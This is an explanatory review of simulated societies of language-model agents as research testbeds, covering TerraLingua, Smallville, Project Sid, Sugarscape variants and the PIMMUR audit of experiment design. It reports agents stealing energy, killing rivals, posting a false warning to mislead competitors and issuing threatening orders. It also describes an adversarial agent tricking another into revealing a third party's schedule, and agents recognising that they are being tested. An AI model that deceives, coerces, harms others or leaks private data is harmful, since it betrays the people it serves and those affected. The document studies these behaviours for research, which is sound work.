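# Simulated societies as testbeds for AI social behaviour: emergence, safety limits, reproducibility and transparency

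## What a simulated society of AI agents is

A simulated society of AI agents is a computer simulation in which several programs, each using a language model to choose its actions, share a world and must respond to what the others do. Researchers build these simulations to see which social patterns form, such as whether the agents share or steal, and whether they make rules and keep them. The method in its current form dates from about 2023, but most of its design comes from older social simulations, whose agents followed a few fixed rules.

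*TerraLingua* (2026), by researchers at Cognizant AI Lab and the University of Texas at Austin, describes a grid world where every agent loses one unit of energy per turn and dies when it has none left. An agent named being2 begins with 50 units. There is food a few cells away in several directions, and another agent, being12, is nearby. On its first turn, being2 takes 10 units from being12 and ends the turn with 59. It then has two messages, one from being12, which is heading for food to the north, and a greeting from a third agent, being15, which describes itself as friendly. being2 answers neither and tries to take another 20 units from being12. The note it keeps for its next turn lists being15 as "friendly" and being12 as "recently stole 10".

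The experimenters did not tell being2 to steal, but their set-up favoured it. They gave this agent an agreeableness score of −0.825, on a scale whose low end is described in their prompt as "toughminded, critical, aggressive", and they included competing and fighting in the same prompt among the goals an agent might pick. So even at the first move, it is hard to tell how much of the behaviour comes from the language model and how much from the people who built the world.

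A *simulated society* is several agents acting over time in one shared artificial world, where each agent's actions change what the others face. Two agents seeking the same patch of food would qualify, but not ten agents solving separate puzzles on one machine. An *agent* is a program in which a language model repeatedly reads a description of its situation and chooses an action. *Agentic Large Language Models, a survey* (Plaat, van Duijn and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes agents, which reason, act and interact, from bare models, which predict. The *world* is the software around the agents that tracks where everything is and who has what. A *run* is one complete history from a given starting state. In *TerraLingua*, a run lasts at most 3,000 time steps and stops early if the last agent dies.

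### One time step

At the start of each step, the software writes a text for each agent. In *TerraLingua*, this text lists whatever lies within a fixed radius, with coordinates relative to the agent, along with the agent's energy, remaining lifetime, personality scores, possessions, incoming messages and available actions. It also includes the agent's memory, a short note the agent wrote on the previous step, of which the software keeps at most 250 tokens (words or pieces of words). The language model does not learn during a run, and it receives nothing about the agent's past except that note and a record of the preceding step. If an agent steals something and the theft no longer appears in either, the agent has no memory of it.

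The model returns one action, a new note and, optionally, a message to everyone in range. The software determines what happens. It offers an action only when its conditions are met. Taking energy, for example, requires another agent nearby, and editing one of the text markers that agents leave on the ground requires standing on it or carrying it. The software doesn't create markers longer than 500 tokens. Once every agent has chosen, it carries out the actions in random order. Each cell holds only one agent, so the order can determine which of two agents gets a cell they both try to enter. Each agent's next description includes the new positions, energy levels and messages that it is close enough to perceive.

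Let *s* be the state of the world, *oᵢ* the part of it that agent *i* perceives, and *mᵢ* the agent's memory. The model draws an action *aᵢ* and a new memory from a probability distribution that depends on *oᵢ* and *mᵢ*. The software then computes the next state from *s* and all the actions *a₁, …, aₙ*. Each agent's next observation, and therefore its next action, depends on what all the agents did. Both the model's draw and the order of execution introduce randomness.

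### What a benchmark leaves out

The usual way to evaluate an AI agent is a benchmark, which gives one agent one task and produces a score. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026), a study from the company Emergence AI, compares such tests to exams, with a clean environment and a mark after minutes or hours. The company is selling an alternative, so it has an interest in the comparison, but it acknowledges in its own post about the platform, *EMERGENCE WORLD*, that benchmarks measure short, bounded tasks well.

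In a single-agent benchmark, *n* = 1 in the loop above, so the agent never observes another agent's behaviour. The test therefore cannot reveal that an agent picks up bad habits from its neighbours, that agents from two vendors fail to coordinate, or that a group goes wrong although each member would pass alone. In one such case, reported by Emergence AI, agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 committed no crimes in a world of their own but committed some in a world they shared with other companies' models. The company says it is not making a causal claim about the models. Short tests also miss effects that take time to develop. A slight bias in how an agent treats risk may have no effect in an hour but a considerable one over two weeks, once the agent's own memory and its neighbours' reactions have amplified it.

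A benchmark still has the advantage that its designers know the right answer. A simulated society has no right answer, so somebody has to decide what to count, and two observers can disagree about whether the same run went well. Akkil and colleagues, for instance, add up all the votes that agents cast on all proposals in a world and treat a share of more than 85% in favour as a sign of rubber-stamping, but another reader might take the same share as a sign that the agents agree.

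### From fixed rules to language models

Holme and Tsvetkova (2025), in *Artificially intelligent agents in the social and behavioral sciences*, date the first social-science doctoral thesis based on computer simulation to only about five years after the ENIAC, the first programmable computer, began operating. The economist Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, from around 1970, is probably the best-known of the early models. Households of two kinds live on a grid, and a household moves when too few of its neighbours are of its own kind. Even when every household would be content as a local minority, the two kinds end up living largely apart, an outcome that no household wants and no rule in the model specifies.

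In 1996 Joshua Epstein and Robert Axtell published Sugarscape, a simulation in which agents eat sugar that grows on a grid. According to *From Agent Simulation to Social Simulator* (2025), an agent looks at every cell within its range of vision and moves to the one with the most sugar, or the nearest of these if several tie. In the version documented in *Sugarscape Leicester*, each agent has a store of sugar, a rate at which it burns sugar and a range of vision. Each turn, the agents act one at a time in random order, and then the cells regrow their sugar. A few more rules let the agents trade, inherit, fight and spread disease.

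The step is recognisably the one that being2 goes through, except that a language model replaces the rule. Holme and Tsvetkova quote the AI pioneer Edward Feigenbaum, who in 1963 praised computer simulation for its discipline, because a program that lacks a necessary mechanism will not run. A simulation with language-model agents runs anyway, because the model draws on its training to fill in whatever the experimenter left unspecified. This is why an agent can write a manifesto without anyone having programmed it to, and why a reader can no longer trace a social pattern to a short list of rules.

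Worlds of this sort became prominent in 2023 with Smallville, a small town of language-model characters built at Stanford, and grew with Project Sid, which put larger populations into the game Minecraft. In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) adapted Sugarscape for language models, placing agents on a 30 × 30 grid with energy in place of sugar and no instruction to survive. In one test, two agents stood side by side with 20 units of energy each and no food anywhere. GPT-4o attacked the other agent, killing it and taking its energy, in 83.3% of trials, while Claude 3.5 Haiku gave energy away in 83.3%. The percentages in that comparison are all multiples of one sixth, which suggests about six trials per model, and newer models have since replaced these. The two models behaved differently under the same world rules, whereas Epstein and Axtell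 had to write a different rule to get a different behaviour.

In a later version, *You Only Align Once* (2026), 100 agents need both sugar and spice and mostly have to trade for one of them. Each agent's policy is a set of plain English sentences, which it can rewrite after being cheated.

### The word "terrarium"

A terrarium is a closed glass case for keeping and observing plants or small animals. Several research groups use the word for simulated worlds, but they mean rather different things by it.

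Kremer-Herman, Gupta and Severson (2024), in *Blueprints for Machine Ethics*, call their platform a digital terrarium. It is an extended Sugarscape whose agents use an explicit ethical theory, such as Jeremy Bentham's utilitarianism, to calculate what to do. The platform has no language model, so its agents are not AI agents by the definition above, though the method is closely related.

*Terrarium* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2025), from the University of Massachusetts Amherst, describes a security testbed of the same name. Language-model agents do jobs such as scheduling meetings by posting to a shared board, and the researchers attack them. In the example on the project's page, an adversarial agent asks another agent whom it is meeting and when, claiming it needs this to choose a time slot. The other agent reveals a third party's preferred hours and the building where that party has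 a meeting.

*An AI Terrarium for understanding intermediated and personal communication* describes a University of Wisconsin–Madison project, led by the psychologist Timothy Rogers, to study people by building simulated personas that change their beliefs the way humans do. The researchers plan to tune the personas on panel surveys and behavioural experiments, and to match some of them to individual participants as "digital twins". They would then let the twins talk to one another and test how they respond to message campaigns, news feeds or rules of interaction, on subjects from vaccine scepticism to electoral misinformation. Field studies of these interventions are expensive and raise concerns about manipulating users. The researchers would take the strategies that look promising in simulation into controlled laboratory experiments on messaging platforms.

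### Predicting people and studying agents

The Wisconsin project and *TerraLingua* both have language models exchange messages in an artificial setting, but for different purposes. The Wisconsin project uses the model as a stand-in for a person, while *TerraLingua* studies the agents themselves in a grid world. Holme and Tsvetkova distinguish AI as a "digital twin" of people or institutions from AI agents as social actors in their own right. Much of the literature does not make this distinction. The survey by Plaat and colleagues, for example, groups social-science simulation with the emergent behaviour of agents.

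How a result should be read depends on whether the simulation is meant to predict human behaviour or to study AI agents themselves. The agents in *TerraLingua* were mostly cooperative. Altruistic acts such as sharing energy occurred in every condition, and conflict, deception and killing were rare. *TerraLingua* attributes this to the training that makes commercial language models agreeable. That agreeableness is a distortion if the aim is to predict how people behave when food is short, but it may be the main result if the aim is to learn how AI agents behave when resources are short. The experimenters had added personality scales for honesty and dominance partly to counterbalance it. This makes the society more varied, and perhaps more like a human one, but it also makes the agents less like the ones companies deploy, which are not usually given scores for traits such as aggression.

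Claims about people and claims about AI agents therefore need different evidence. A claim about people needs data from people, which the Wisconsin plan includes in the surveys that shape the personas and the laboratory experiments that check them. A match with human behaviour does not support a claim about AI agents. If simulated trading agents form a cartel, what matters is whether agents with the same model and similar tools and instructions do so in real use, regardless of whether human traders would.

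A Chinese press report, 虎嗅网's *AI替主人社交一个月，当了147次红娘* (2026), describes a temporary community in California where 239 residents each brought their own AI agent for four weeks in June 2026. The agents looked for people their owners might like to meet and recommended 572 meetings, of which both sides accepted 147. On a forum that the residents set up for them, the agents published 469 posts and drafted a charter on how agents should behave towards one another. This is mildly encouraging for simulation as a method, because simulated agents write charters too. However, a press account is not enough to establish how far the owners' instructions shaped the charter, and a proper test would require building a matching simulated village and comparing the two.

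### Safe, repeatable and open to inspection

A testbed for AI agents must be safe, meaning that nothing the agents do inside it causes harm outside. Other researchers must also be able to repeat what happened and see how it came about. A sufficiently small and closed world can meet all of these requirements. But researchers want the world to be open so that agents can do things nobody scripted, and openness makes each requirement harder to meet.

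Akkil and colleagues connect their simulated world to live weather, news and the internet, within sandboxed limits, because deployed agents also face events that nobody scripted. This weakens safety most directly, since every connection is also a possible way for agents to get out of the sandbox. Live signals also make experiments harder to repeat, because the same news will not recur, so the platform lets experimenters switch them off.

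Repeating a run is difficult even in a simulation with fixed rules, no language and no internet access. *The Specification of Sugarscape* (2015) is an attempt to write Epstein and Axtell's rules in formal notation. It places the burning of an agent's sugar at the start of the turn, because the original text never states the timing explicitly. Akkil and colleagues give their agents more than 120 tools and let them write new ones, which makes a run harder still to repeat.

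Researchers can read what the agents write, and a full log of a run preserves every message and note. But a single run of *TerraLingua* can produce thousands of written artifacts, too many for its researchers to study by hand, so they had another language model read and label them. A narrower world, with fewer connections, a shorter list of actions and a cap on what agents may write, would make all this easier, but it would also remove some of the behaviour the researchers had hoped to see.

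## When a social pattern counts as emergent

In the strict sense, an *emergent pattern* is a regularity of the group that depends on interaction and that nobody wrote into the world's rules or into any agent's instructions. Researchers usually call the unscripted behaviour they hope to see *emergent*, but often they mean little more than that it surprised them. *TerraLingua Is Now Open* (Cognizant AI Lab, 2026), which announces a public version of the grid world, reports that the results surprised even the team that built it. Surprise depends on the observer, so it cannot show whether the agents produced something together.

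### Weak emergence

The philosopher Mark Bedau supplied a good starting point in *Weak Emergence* (1997). He considered systems with many small parts and a fixed rule for how each part changes. A large-scale state of such a system is weakly emergent if it follows from that rule and the outside conditions, but can be derived only by simulating the system step by step.

The Game of Life, a grid of cells that are either live or dead, is a standard example of emergence. A live cell stays alive if it has two or three live neighbours, and a dead cell comes alive if it has exactly three. One starting pattern of five live cells changes for 1,103 steps before it settles into stable and repeating shapes. Although the rules are short, people learned that number by running the game.

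Bedau's emergence is "weak" because it requires only the parts and the rule they follow. Studies of simulated societies do not need to assume strong emergence, the more contested claim that a whole has powers that its parts and their interactions cannot explain, even in principle.

With language-model agents, however, weak emergence is too easy to achieve. The rule for each part includes a model with billions of parameters, and usually the only way to find out what it will write is to run it. Even a poem written by one agent in an empty world would count as weakly emergent. So to make a claim about a society, a researcher needs a way to separate what the group did from what the model would have done anyway.

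### Four checks

Four checks do most of this work:

- The instruction check: neither the agents' instructions nor the world's rules name the pattern.
- The lone-agent check: one agent by itself does not show it.
- The interaction check: the pattern weakens when the experimenter cuts interaction between the agents.
- The recital check: the pattern is more than a repetition of text that the model read in training.

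Suppose a pattern appears in a fraction *f* of ordinary runs, a fraction *f₁* of runs with a single agent, and a fraction *f₀* of runs with the usual number of agents who cannot perceive one another. If the pattern is emergent, *f₁* should be close to zero and *f₀* should be clearly below *f*.

Both comparisons are necessary. If each agent, left alone, has a 10% chance of writing a constitution during its life, a single-agent run will usually produce none. But in a world of 20 such agents, the chance of at least one constitution is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%, even if no agent reads anything another has written. An observer would probably attribute the constitution to the society, and only the run with 20 isolated agents would show that one is just as likely without interaction.

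The lone-agent check is uninformative for patterns such as trade or quarrels, which require more than one agent. Agents also interact through several channels, such as sight, messages, gifts and written notes, and an experimenter may cut one and leave the rest open. Instructions can suggest a result without naming it, so the instruction check is a matter of degree.

### The party in Smallville

In Smallville, the designers set up part of the best-known story and the agents produced the rest. Park, Morris and colleagues (2023) ran 25 agents on GPT-3.5 in a small simulated town for two days of game time, as described in *Generative Agents*. Each agent started with a paragraph about its occupation and acquaintances. The team gave an agent called Isabella the intention of holding a party at Hobbs Cafe from 5 to 7 p.m. on Valentine's Day, gave Maria a crush on Klaus, and made Sam a candidate for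 mayor.

At the end of the two days, the researchers questioned every agent. Knowledge of the party had spread from one agent to 13, and knowledge of Sam's candidacy from one to eight. The researchers checked each claim by searching the agent's memory for the conversation in which it had heard the news, and they found no invented answers. Of the 12 agents that had heard about the party from Isabella or others, five came. Three of the other seven cited other commitments, and four expressed interest but had never put the party into their plans for the day.

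The agents also got to know one another. The share of pairs in which each agent knew of the other rose from 0.167 to 0.74, or from about 50 to 222 of the 300 possible pairs among 25 agents.

Joon Sung Park, who led the work, said in Stanford HAI's *Computational Agents Exhibit Believable Humanlike Behavior* that the team "didn't design anything at a societal level". That is a fairer description of how the news spread than of the party. Isabella's instructions name the party, so its existence fails the instruction check, and Maria's invitation to Klaus owes much to the planted crush. But nobody told the other agents to pass the news on, and they cannot have recited it from training text, since none contains the time and place of Isabella's party.

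Attendance is harder to classify. An agent could arrive at the right cafe at five o'clock only if it had heard the news, but its readiness to accept an invitation may have come from training. Park and colleagues noticed that their agents were too cooperative. Isabella rarely rejected a suggestion for the party, even when another agent proposed a Shakespeare reading or a professional networking event. The influence of training was more obvious when one agent described a neighbour named Adam Smith as the economist who wrote *Wealth of Nations*.

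Park and colleagues did not run the town with conversation switched off. They did compare versions of the agents without access to observations, plans or reflections, but only in interviews after the simulation, because re-running the town would have sent each version down a different path. Their evidence for interaction is therefore a record of who told whom. Such a record is nearly as good as an experiment for news that starts with one agent, but it would be much weaker evidence for a habit or a norm, which every agent might have had from the start.

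### Jobs in Project Sid

Project Sid, which the company Altera published in 2024, comes closer to an experiment. In one of its Minecraft studies, 30 agents began with the same character and the same goal of running an efficient village. They settled into different jobs, including farmer, miner, guard and explorer. When the researchers removed the part of the program that lets agents perceive and think about one another, this division of labour largely disappeared.

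The villagers' jobs also depended on their shared goal. A village with a military goal produced scouts and strategists, and one with an artistic goal produced curators and collectors. The instructions did not list these jobs, but they greatly narrowed the choice. The names of the jobs may well come from training, since people have written a lot about Minecraft villages with farmers and miners.

Training cannot easily explain why agents that began alike ended up with different jobs. Randomness in the model's output could explain some of the difference, but randomness alone did not keep the jobs distinct when the researchers removed the agents' awareness of one another. There is therefore a reasonable case that the division of labour was emergent, even if the jobs themselves were familiar.

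### The world of TerraLingua

*TerraLingua* (2026) includes more comparisons than either of these studies. Its 20 agents start at random positions on a grid of 50 × 50 cells. An agent that walks off one edge reappears on the opposite one, so there are no corners to defend. Some cells contain food, which may spoil before an agent reaches it. Agents see only a short distance, so they can learn about food farther away only from a message or a note.

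Agents have a fixed lifespan of 100 steps. An agent with enough energy can reproduce without a partner. Its offspring inherits its personality scores, which range from −1 to 1. Each score has a 50% chance of changing by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.3. The researchers programmed this inheritance, so the fact that personalities evolve is not emergent, although the direction in which they evolve might be.

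If the world has a culture, it is in the artifacts, which are text markers that agents leave on the ground. The agent that makes an artifact chooses how long it will last, which can be forever. An agent that later enters the same cell sees the text in its next prompt and can edit, take or destroy the artifact. Since the language model does not learn during a run, a generation can pass on what it has learned only through messages or artifacts.

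An agent in being2's position on its first turn, before the theft, has 50 units of energy. In the printed example, four items of food lie to the north-east, at (4, 3), (3, 5), (4, 6) and (6, 4) relative to the agent, and each provides 10 units. The agent moves one cell per step, never diagonally, and each step uses one unit. If nobody else takes the food and none of it spoils, the agent's energy changes as follows.

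| Step | Action | Energy afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Starts | 50 |
| 7 | Eats at (4, 3) | 50 − 7 + 10 = 53 |
| 10 | Eats at (3, 5) | 53 − 3 + 10 = 60 |
| 12 | Eats at (4, 6) | 60 − 2 + 10 = 68 |
| 16 | Eats at (6, 4) | 68 − 4 + 10 = 74 |
| 17 | Reproduces, with no extra gift to the offspring | 74 − 1 − 50 = 23 |

The agent now has 83 steps of life left and enough energy for 23, so it needs six more items of food to reach old age. Over a whole life, an agent that reproduces once uses 100 units of energy on living and 50 on its offspring. It starts with 50, so it must find ten items of food. If most agents fail to find that much, the population dies out.

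Stealing is much quicker than collecting food. An agent that takes 10 units from a neighbour is 9 units better off after one step, whereas the nearest food in being2's view was six steps away and would have brought a net gain of 4. The list of actions also lets a thief take any amount, up to all the victim has. The rules reward theft, so the agents' general restraint probably came from the model's training.

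### Eight versions of the world

The researchers ran eight conditions five times each, for a total of 40 runs. Every agent used the same model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a fairly small open model. In the core condition, food was scarce and lay in clusters. Agents had personality scores and saw a record of one previous step. In a short paragraph at the end of the prompt, the researchers told them they were free to choose their own goals. Making an artifact used no resources. Five of the other conditions changed these settings as follows.

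| Version | Change from the core version | Average length of run, in steps | Artifacts per agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core | None | 1,671.4 | 5.31 |
| Long memory | Agents see the last 20 steps | 755.2 | 2.84 |
| No motivation | No closing paragraph about goals | 1,589.8 | 2.33 |
| Creative | The closing paragraph urges agents to create and innovate | 107.8 | 9.62 |
| Inert | Agents can make artifacts but never perceive them afterwards | 2,250.6 | 3.29 |
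| Abundance | Plentiful food, spread evenly, and the last 20 steps visible | 418.6 | 3.70 |

In the remaining two versions, the researchers either removed the personality scores or deducted 10 units of energy, the equivalent of one item of food, for every artifact, such as a note.

The creative agents wrote a great deal and hardly foraged or reproduced. Their runs averaged 107.8 steps and an agent's lifespan was 100, so the founders left almost no successors. The core version lasted nearly 17 lifetimes on average and steadily produced artifacts. Its agents differed from those in the no-motivation version only in a closing paragraph that tells them, among other things, that "artifact effects" await their discovery. Removing this paragraph barely shortened the runs but cut the number of artifacts per agent by more than half, so a good part of the writing in the core version seems to depend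 on a hint.

Runs with 20 visible steps were shorter, and the researchers conclude that the longer memory overloaded the agents. This may be true of the model they used, but there is little reason to expect the same result from a stronger model, which copes better with long prompts.

Averages over five runs also call for some caution when run lengths vary this much. An average of 1,671 steps could come from five similar runs, or from two that reached the 3,000-step limit and three that died out before step 1,000.

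### When agents could not read what others wrote

In TerraLingua, the inert version comes closest to the interaction check. It closed the written channel, but agents could still see one another, send messages and exchange energy.

Altruism dropped in this version, and individual aggression reached its highest level of any version. The observer model that labelled the records, which the team calls the AI Anthropologist, detected less division of labour and collective memory among groups than in any other version. The population also split into more communities, 16.6 on average. The drop in division of labour is some evidence that it is emergent and that it depends on shared writing in particular.

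By contrast, the observer model found shared norms most often in the inert version, at 0.63 per community. The researchers interpret this as a sign that agents passed norms on by talking, and that these norms did not last. But each agent may already have had similar norms from training and simply stated them. Comparing the eight versions cannot separate these explanations, because agents could send messages in every version.

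The researchers also reconstructed lineages, which are chains of artifacts that each build on an earlier one. For each new artifact, the observer model judged which older ones had influenced it. The longest chains averaged 175 links in the core version and 51 in the inert version. This is good evidence that reading mattered, especially because the inert runs lasted longer and gave chains more time to grow.

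But 51 is still a long chain for agents that could not see any existing artifact. Some links may reflect what an agent remembered of its own writing, or what it learned about another agent's writing from a message. Others may be errors, since agents running on one model tend to write similar things, and an observer can easily mistake that similarity for copying. The figure of 51 is therefore a rough baseline, and only the core version's depth beyond it clearly counts as evidence of cumulative culture.

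The long-memory version had even deeper lineages than the core version, although its runs were less than half as long. Its longest lineages averaged 200 links. This fits poorly with the researchers' conclusion that more memory did not help cultural development. They base their comparison partly on depth relative to the longest chain in each run, and the core version scores higher on that measure.

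On average, 40.64% of the agents in an artifact's own community read it, compared with 5.98% of agents outside. This gap is weaker evidence that groups have their own literature than it appears, because it partly results from how the researchers defined a community. They grouped agents by how much they had interacted, and weighted exchanging an artifact ten times as heavily as exchanging a message. Agents that live near one another also come across the same artifacts, since they have to enter a cell to read what is there.

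### When food was plentiful

The observer model detected more aggression, punishment and territorial conflict among groups in the abundance version than in any other. One agent took 20 units from another and said it was continuing to assert dominance in the area. Agents interacted often, but a smaller share of their interactions took place within their own community. The researchers argue that moderate scarcity makes cooperation worthwhile and agents with enough to eat turn to defending territory.

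However, the comparison does not isolate scarcity, because the abundance version changed the amount of food, its distribution and the length of the agents' memory. The long-memory version is a fairer comparison because it also has 20 visible steps. Its runs lasted 755.2 steps on average, against 418.6 with abundant food, so something about the richer world seems to have harmed its population. It is unclear whether the cause was the quantity of food or its even spread. Agents in both versions also gave energy away more often than agents elsewhere, so those in the abundance version were both more generous and more violent than those in the core version.

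### Why runs took different courses

In Cognizant AI Lab's *What Happens When AI Agents Build Societies* (2026), runs of the same version could end very differently, which the researchers trace to particular innovations and forms of organisation. An early artifact shapes what follows when many later ones build on it. In one run, greetings led to lists of shared projects, then to rules for sharing energy, and finally to a master plan for coordination. Artifacts with many ancestors and many descendants were common in the core and creative versions but rare or absent in the inert and abundance versions.

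This is plausible and fits what Bedau's definition suggests, since small events early in a run can have large effects that nobody could have worked out beforehand. But runs of the same version also differed in their starting positions, personalities and food, and in the model's random draws. To show that one artifact changed how a society developed, a researcher would have to restart the run from just before the artifact appeared, leave it out, and observe the result, preferably several times. None of the eight conditions includes this test.

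### Have the agents read it all before?

Language models are trained on constitutions, manifestos, company mission statements and science fiction about artificial beings that learn they are going to die. A model that writes a manifesto in a grid world may therefore be reproducing a familiar kind of text, with very little contribution from the society around it. This is the most serious objection to claims of emergence in such worlds, and it applies most strongly to the results that attract the most attention.

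The best-known episode in TerraLingua is a dispute over authority in one core run. At step 2599, an agent left a protocol for dominating the grid. Four steps later, an artifact called "command beacon" contained an order for all beings to report to (0, 6) and a threat of "decisive action" against any that refused. From step 2664, other artifacts contained calls for autonomy, including the statement that "Mandates are outdated". At step 2790, a new artifact contained a threat to destroy anyone who collaborated without permission. No agent lives longer than 100 steps, so the dispute continued after whoever wrote the first order had died.

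The manifestos reuse language from the orders, which suggests that the agents that wrote them were responding to those orders. But an agent can respond to a text and still be repeating material from its training. If its prompt contains an order, a rebellious reply is one of the most familiar continuations. Interaction may therefore have determined when the manifestos appeared, while their content came from training.

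It would help to know whether any agent obeyed the order. Cognizant AI Lab describes the struggle as taking place through artifacts alone, and an order that no agent follows is only text in the style of an order. This order also fits its world rather badly because coordinates are relative to the reader. (0, 6) means the intended cell only to an agent that reads the order where it was made. An agent that carried the order away, or repeated it in a message, would send others to a different cell.

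Another artifact, the "Energy Sharing Hub", has a similar flaw. Its text reads "Activate to transfer 10 energy", but artifacts are only text and cannot transfer anything. The agent seems to have borrowed the idea from software or games. Other artifacts fit their surroundings much better. One agent left markers along its path, and others later used them to find their way and locate food. Another posted a false warning to draw competitors away while it collected food at a particular spot. Although deceiving competitors is an old idea, the agent needed some grasp of the local situation to apply it there.

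The farewell notes are a weaker case. Cognizant AI Lab presents messages such as "Final breath: The journey was short" as the legacy of agents that recognised their limited lifespan. The prompt tells every agent how much time it has left, and a lone agent with one step left might write the same thing. Without a run of a lone agent for comparison, there is no reason to treat the notes as a social pattern.

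The lab also highlights a guide that assigned roles by personality, with open-minded agents exploring and neurotic ones looking after safety. The researchers had put openness and neuroticism scores in every agent's prompt, so the guide does not clearly pass the instruction check. The right comparison is the version without personality scores. If agents in that version divided their work just as much, the division would not depend on the scores, although the guide's vocabulary plainly does.

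TerraLingua made some of the comparisons that could separate recital from emergence. The inert version shows that lineages and division of labour depend on agents reading one another's work, which recital alone would not predict. The no-motivation version shows how much of the writing depends on one paragraph of the prompt. But none of the eight versions had a single agent or completely isolated agents, so it remains unknown how often the model writes manifestos by itself. All 40 runs also used the same model, DeepSeek, and repeating them with a differently trained model would show which patterns are specific to it.

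A world in which familiar institutions do not work would be a harder test of emergence. Suppose energy lost half its value whenever one agent gave it to another. Agents that kept writing protocols for sharing energy would be repeating patterns from the model's training data. If they instead developed rules suited to that world, and later generations kept to them, it would be difficult to attribute the result to that data.

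The source of a pattern may matter less to someone who wants to know how deployed agents will behave. If agents issue orders to one another because their training data is full of orders, the recipients still have to deal with those orders. The source matters a great deal for TerraLingua's larger claim that scarcity, mortality and shared writing can together produce a cumulative culture. The lineages support that claim better than the manifestos do, because the researchers compared lineages with and without shared reading.

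## Prompts that suggest the result and agents that recognise the experiment

A social pattern in a simulation can come from the experimenter as well as from the model's training. The prompt may contain the expected outcome, as when agents told to distrust strangers go on to distrust them. Even when the prompt doesn't suggest the outcome, the model may infer what the experiment is about and act accordingly. Psychologists, who have the same problem with human participants, call the cues that reveal a study's purpose *demand characteristics*, a term Martin Orne made standard around 1960. Participants who notice these cues often try to help by producing the expected result.

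*When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025) lists minimising such effects and avoiding deception among the main principles of experiments on people. It also examines 12 published papers that ran experiments on language models and finds that their prompts differed widely. Nearly all the experiments left out examples and comprehension questions, so a strange choice might only mean that the model had misread the game.

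Both problems are probably worse with language models than with people. Companies train the models to follow instructions, and the training data usually covers the classic experiments in far more detail than a student volunteer has seen.

### The six PIMMUR principles

One group of researchers has proposed six conditions, abbreviated PIMMUR, that a simulation should meet before anyone uses it to draw conclusions about human society.

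- **Profile:** agents differ in ways that could affect their behaviour, such as background, values or personality. De Marzo and colleagues (2023) broke this principle when they grew a social network from agents that differed only in their names and numbers of friends. Language models prefer some names to others.
- **Interaction:** what one agent produces reaches another agent and can influence it. A prompt that announces that ten peers have all picked option A breaks this principle if the peers don't exist.
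- **Memory:** agents keep something from earlier rounds. In the network built by De Marzo and colleagues, each newcomer answered one question and never acted again.
- **Minimal-Control:** the prompt contains what the simulation needs in order to run, and nothing that pushes agents towards the expected result. Liu and colleagues (2024) studied belief in fake news with a prompt that told agents to show confirmation bias.
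- **Unawareness:** agents cannot tell from their instructions which experiment they are in. Cisneros-Velarde (2024) described likes and dislikes among three individuals in terms so close to a theory from 1946 that every model tested recognised it.
- **Realism:** claims about people rest on a comparison with data from people. A study of how rumours spread among people breaks this principle if it compares its results only with a mathematical model.

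Even a comparison with human data can mislead if it covers only group behaviour. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) compared agents with people in repeated social dilemmas and found that the agents' overall cooperation resembled that of people, but their individual behaviour did not.

Under Minimal-Control's generous exception for personality, a prompt may describe an agent as aggressive but may not tell it to attack when provoked. This would allow being2's low agreeableness score in TerraLingua. Yet *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026), which ran classic psychology experiments on language-model agents, found that a one-sentence persona could erase, weaken or reverse an effect. A personality description can therefore steer an agent as strongly as an instruction.

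### How the audit worked

PIMMUR then checked how well published simulations met the six principles. The team registered its plan in June 2026 and searched four databases in July for work from December 2022 to May 2026, finding 2,575 records after removing duplicates. Three language models voted on which records to keep, leaving 350 papers containing 576 simulations. Two people also screened a random sample of 100 records, and the models' majority vote matched their agreed decisions in 97% of cases.

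To test Unawareness, the researchers gave each simulation's instructions to six recent models and asked them to infer what the experiment was about. To count as identifying the experiment, a model had to correctly name the social phenomenon and describe its mechanism. For Minimal-Control, the researchers gave six models the prompts and the study's stated goal, and asked them to find anything that could steer agents towards that goal. A simulation failed Unawareness if at least three of the six models identified the experiment, and Minimal-Control if at least three found such steering.

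The models identified the experiment in 65.2% of cases, and the researchers report that 50.6% of prompts included constraints that predetermined the outcome. The press account by 虎嗅网 gives the same figures, which match the September 2026 version of the audit. An earlier version covered only 39 papers, 35 of which broke at least one principle.

The models coded whether a prompt contained something that *could* steer the agents, so "predetermined" is too strong a word. To find out whether a sentence produces a result, a researcher has to delete it and run the simulation again. The researchers acknowledge that this was not feasible for 576 simulations. TerraLingua's no-motivation version is a test of this kind.

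The 65.2% figure measures whether models can recognise an experiment when asked, because the question told them to look for a replication of a social experiment and to name what the user was studying. An agent that is busy looking for food may never consider whether it is in an experiment. However, many papers released only some of their prompts, and the percentages exclude missing entries. If papers that omit details also tend to have weaker designs, the true failure rates are higher.

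### Five simulations run again

The researchers also reran five published simulations with designs that met their principles. Four of the reported effects weakened or reversed.

| Simulation | Original design | Change in the rerun | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake news | The prompt asked agents to show confirmation bias | No such request | The share of agents that believed the news fell from 56.11% to 32.78% |
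| Social balance | The prompt stated who liked whom | Agents had to infer this from conversation | Fewer groups of three reached a balanced pattern, such as two friends with a common enemy |
| Telephone game | The prompt asked agents to pass a message on "as accurately as possible" | No request for accuracy | Messages changed more along the chain |
| Herd effect | The prompt listed other agents' answers | Agents heard the others' views in conversation | Agents switched to the others' answer less often |
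| Network growth | Newcomers saw how many friends everyone had | Newcomers talked to everyone before choosing friends | The distribution of friends came closer to the one on Twitter |

The fake-news and telephone results are the most convincing because the researchers compared prompts that differed only in the steering phrase. In the telephone game, they ran 100 chains of 15 agents with each prompt. In the fake-news simulation, agents told to show confirmation bias copied that instruction into their reasoning and endorsed the false story. Without the instruction, many agents asked for independent verification. When the story was that hurricanes had crossed the equator, all the agents rejected it within five rounds in nearly every run.

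The social-balance and herd-effect reruns changed several things at once. In the social-balance rerun, agents described one another in their own words, and a sentiment-scoring program converted the descriptions into likes and dislikes. That conversion may have caused some of the drop in balance. In the herd-effect rerun, the researchers replaced a list of answers with a conversation among agents, and told some of them to favour a particular answer. They concluded that agents unaware of the experiment are harder to influence. But a conversation also shows the majority view less clearly than a list does, and this alone could explain the result.

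Network growth is the exception. The effect survived the rerun and fit human data better, but the explanation for it changed. Newcomers in the original design could pick whoever already had the most friends, whereas in the rerun they chose based on personal impressions. The rerun used 300 agents instead of 2,500 because every newcomer had to talk to every existing member.

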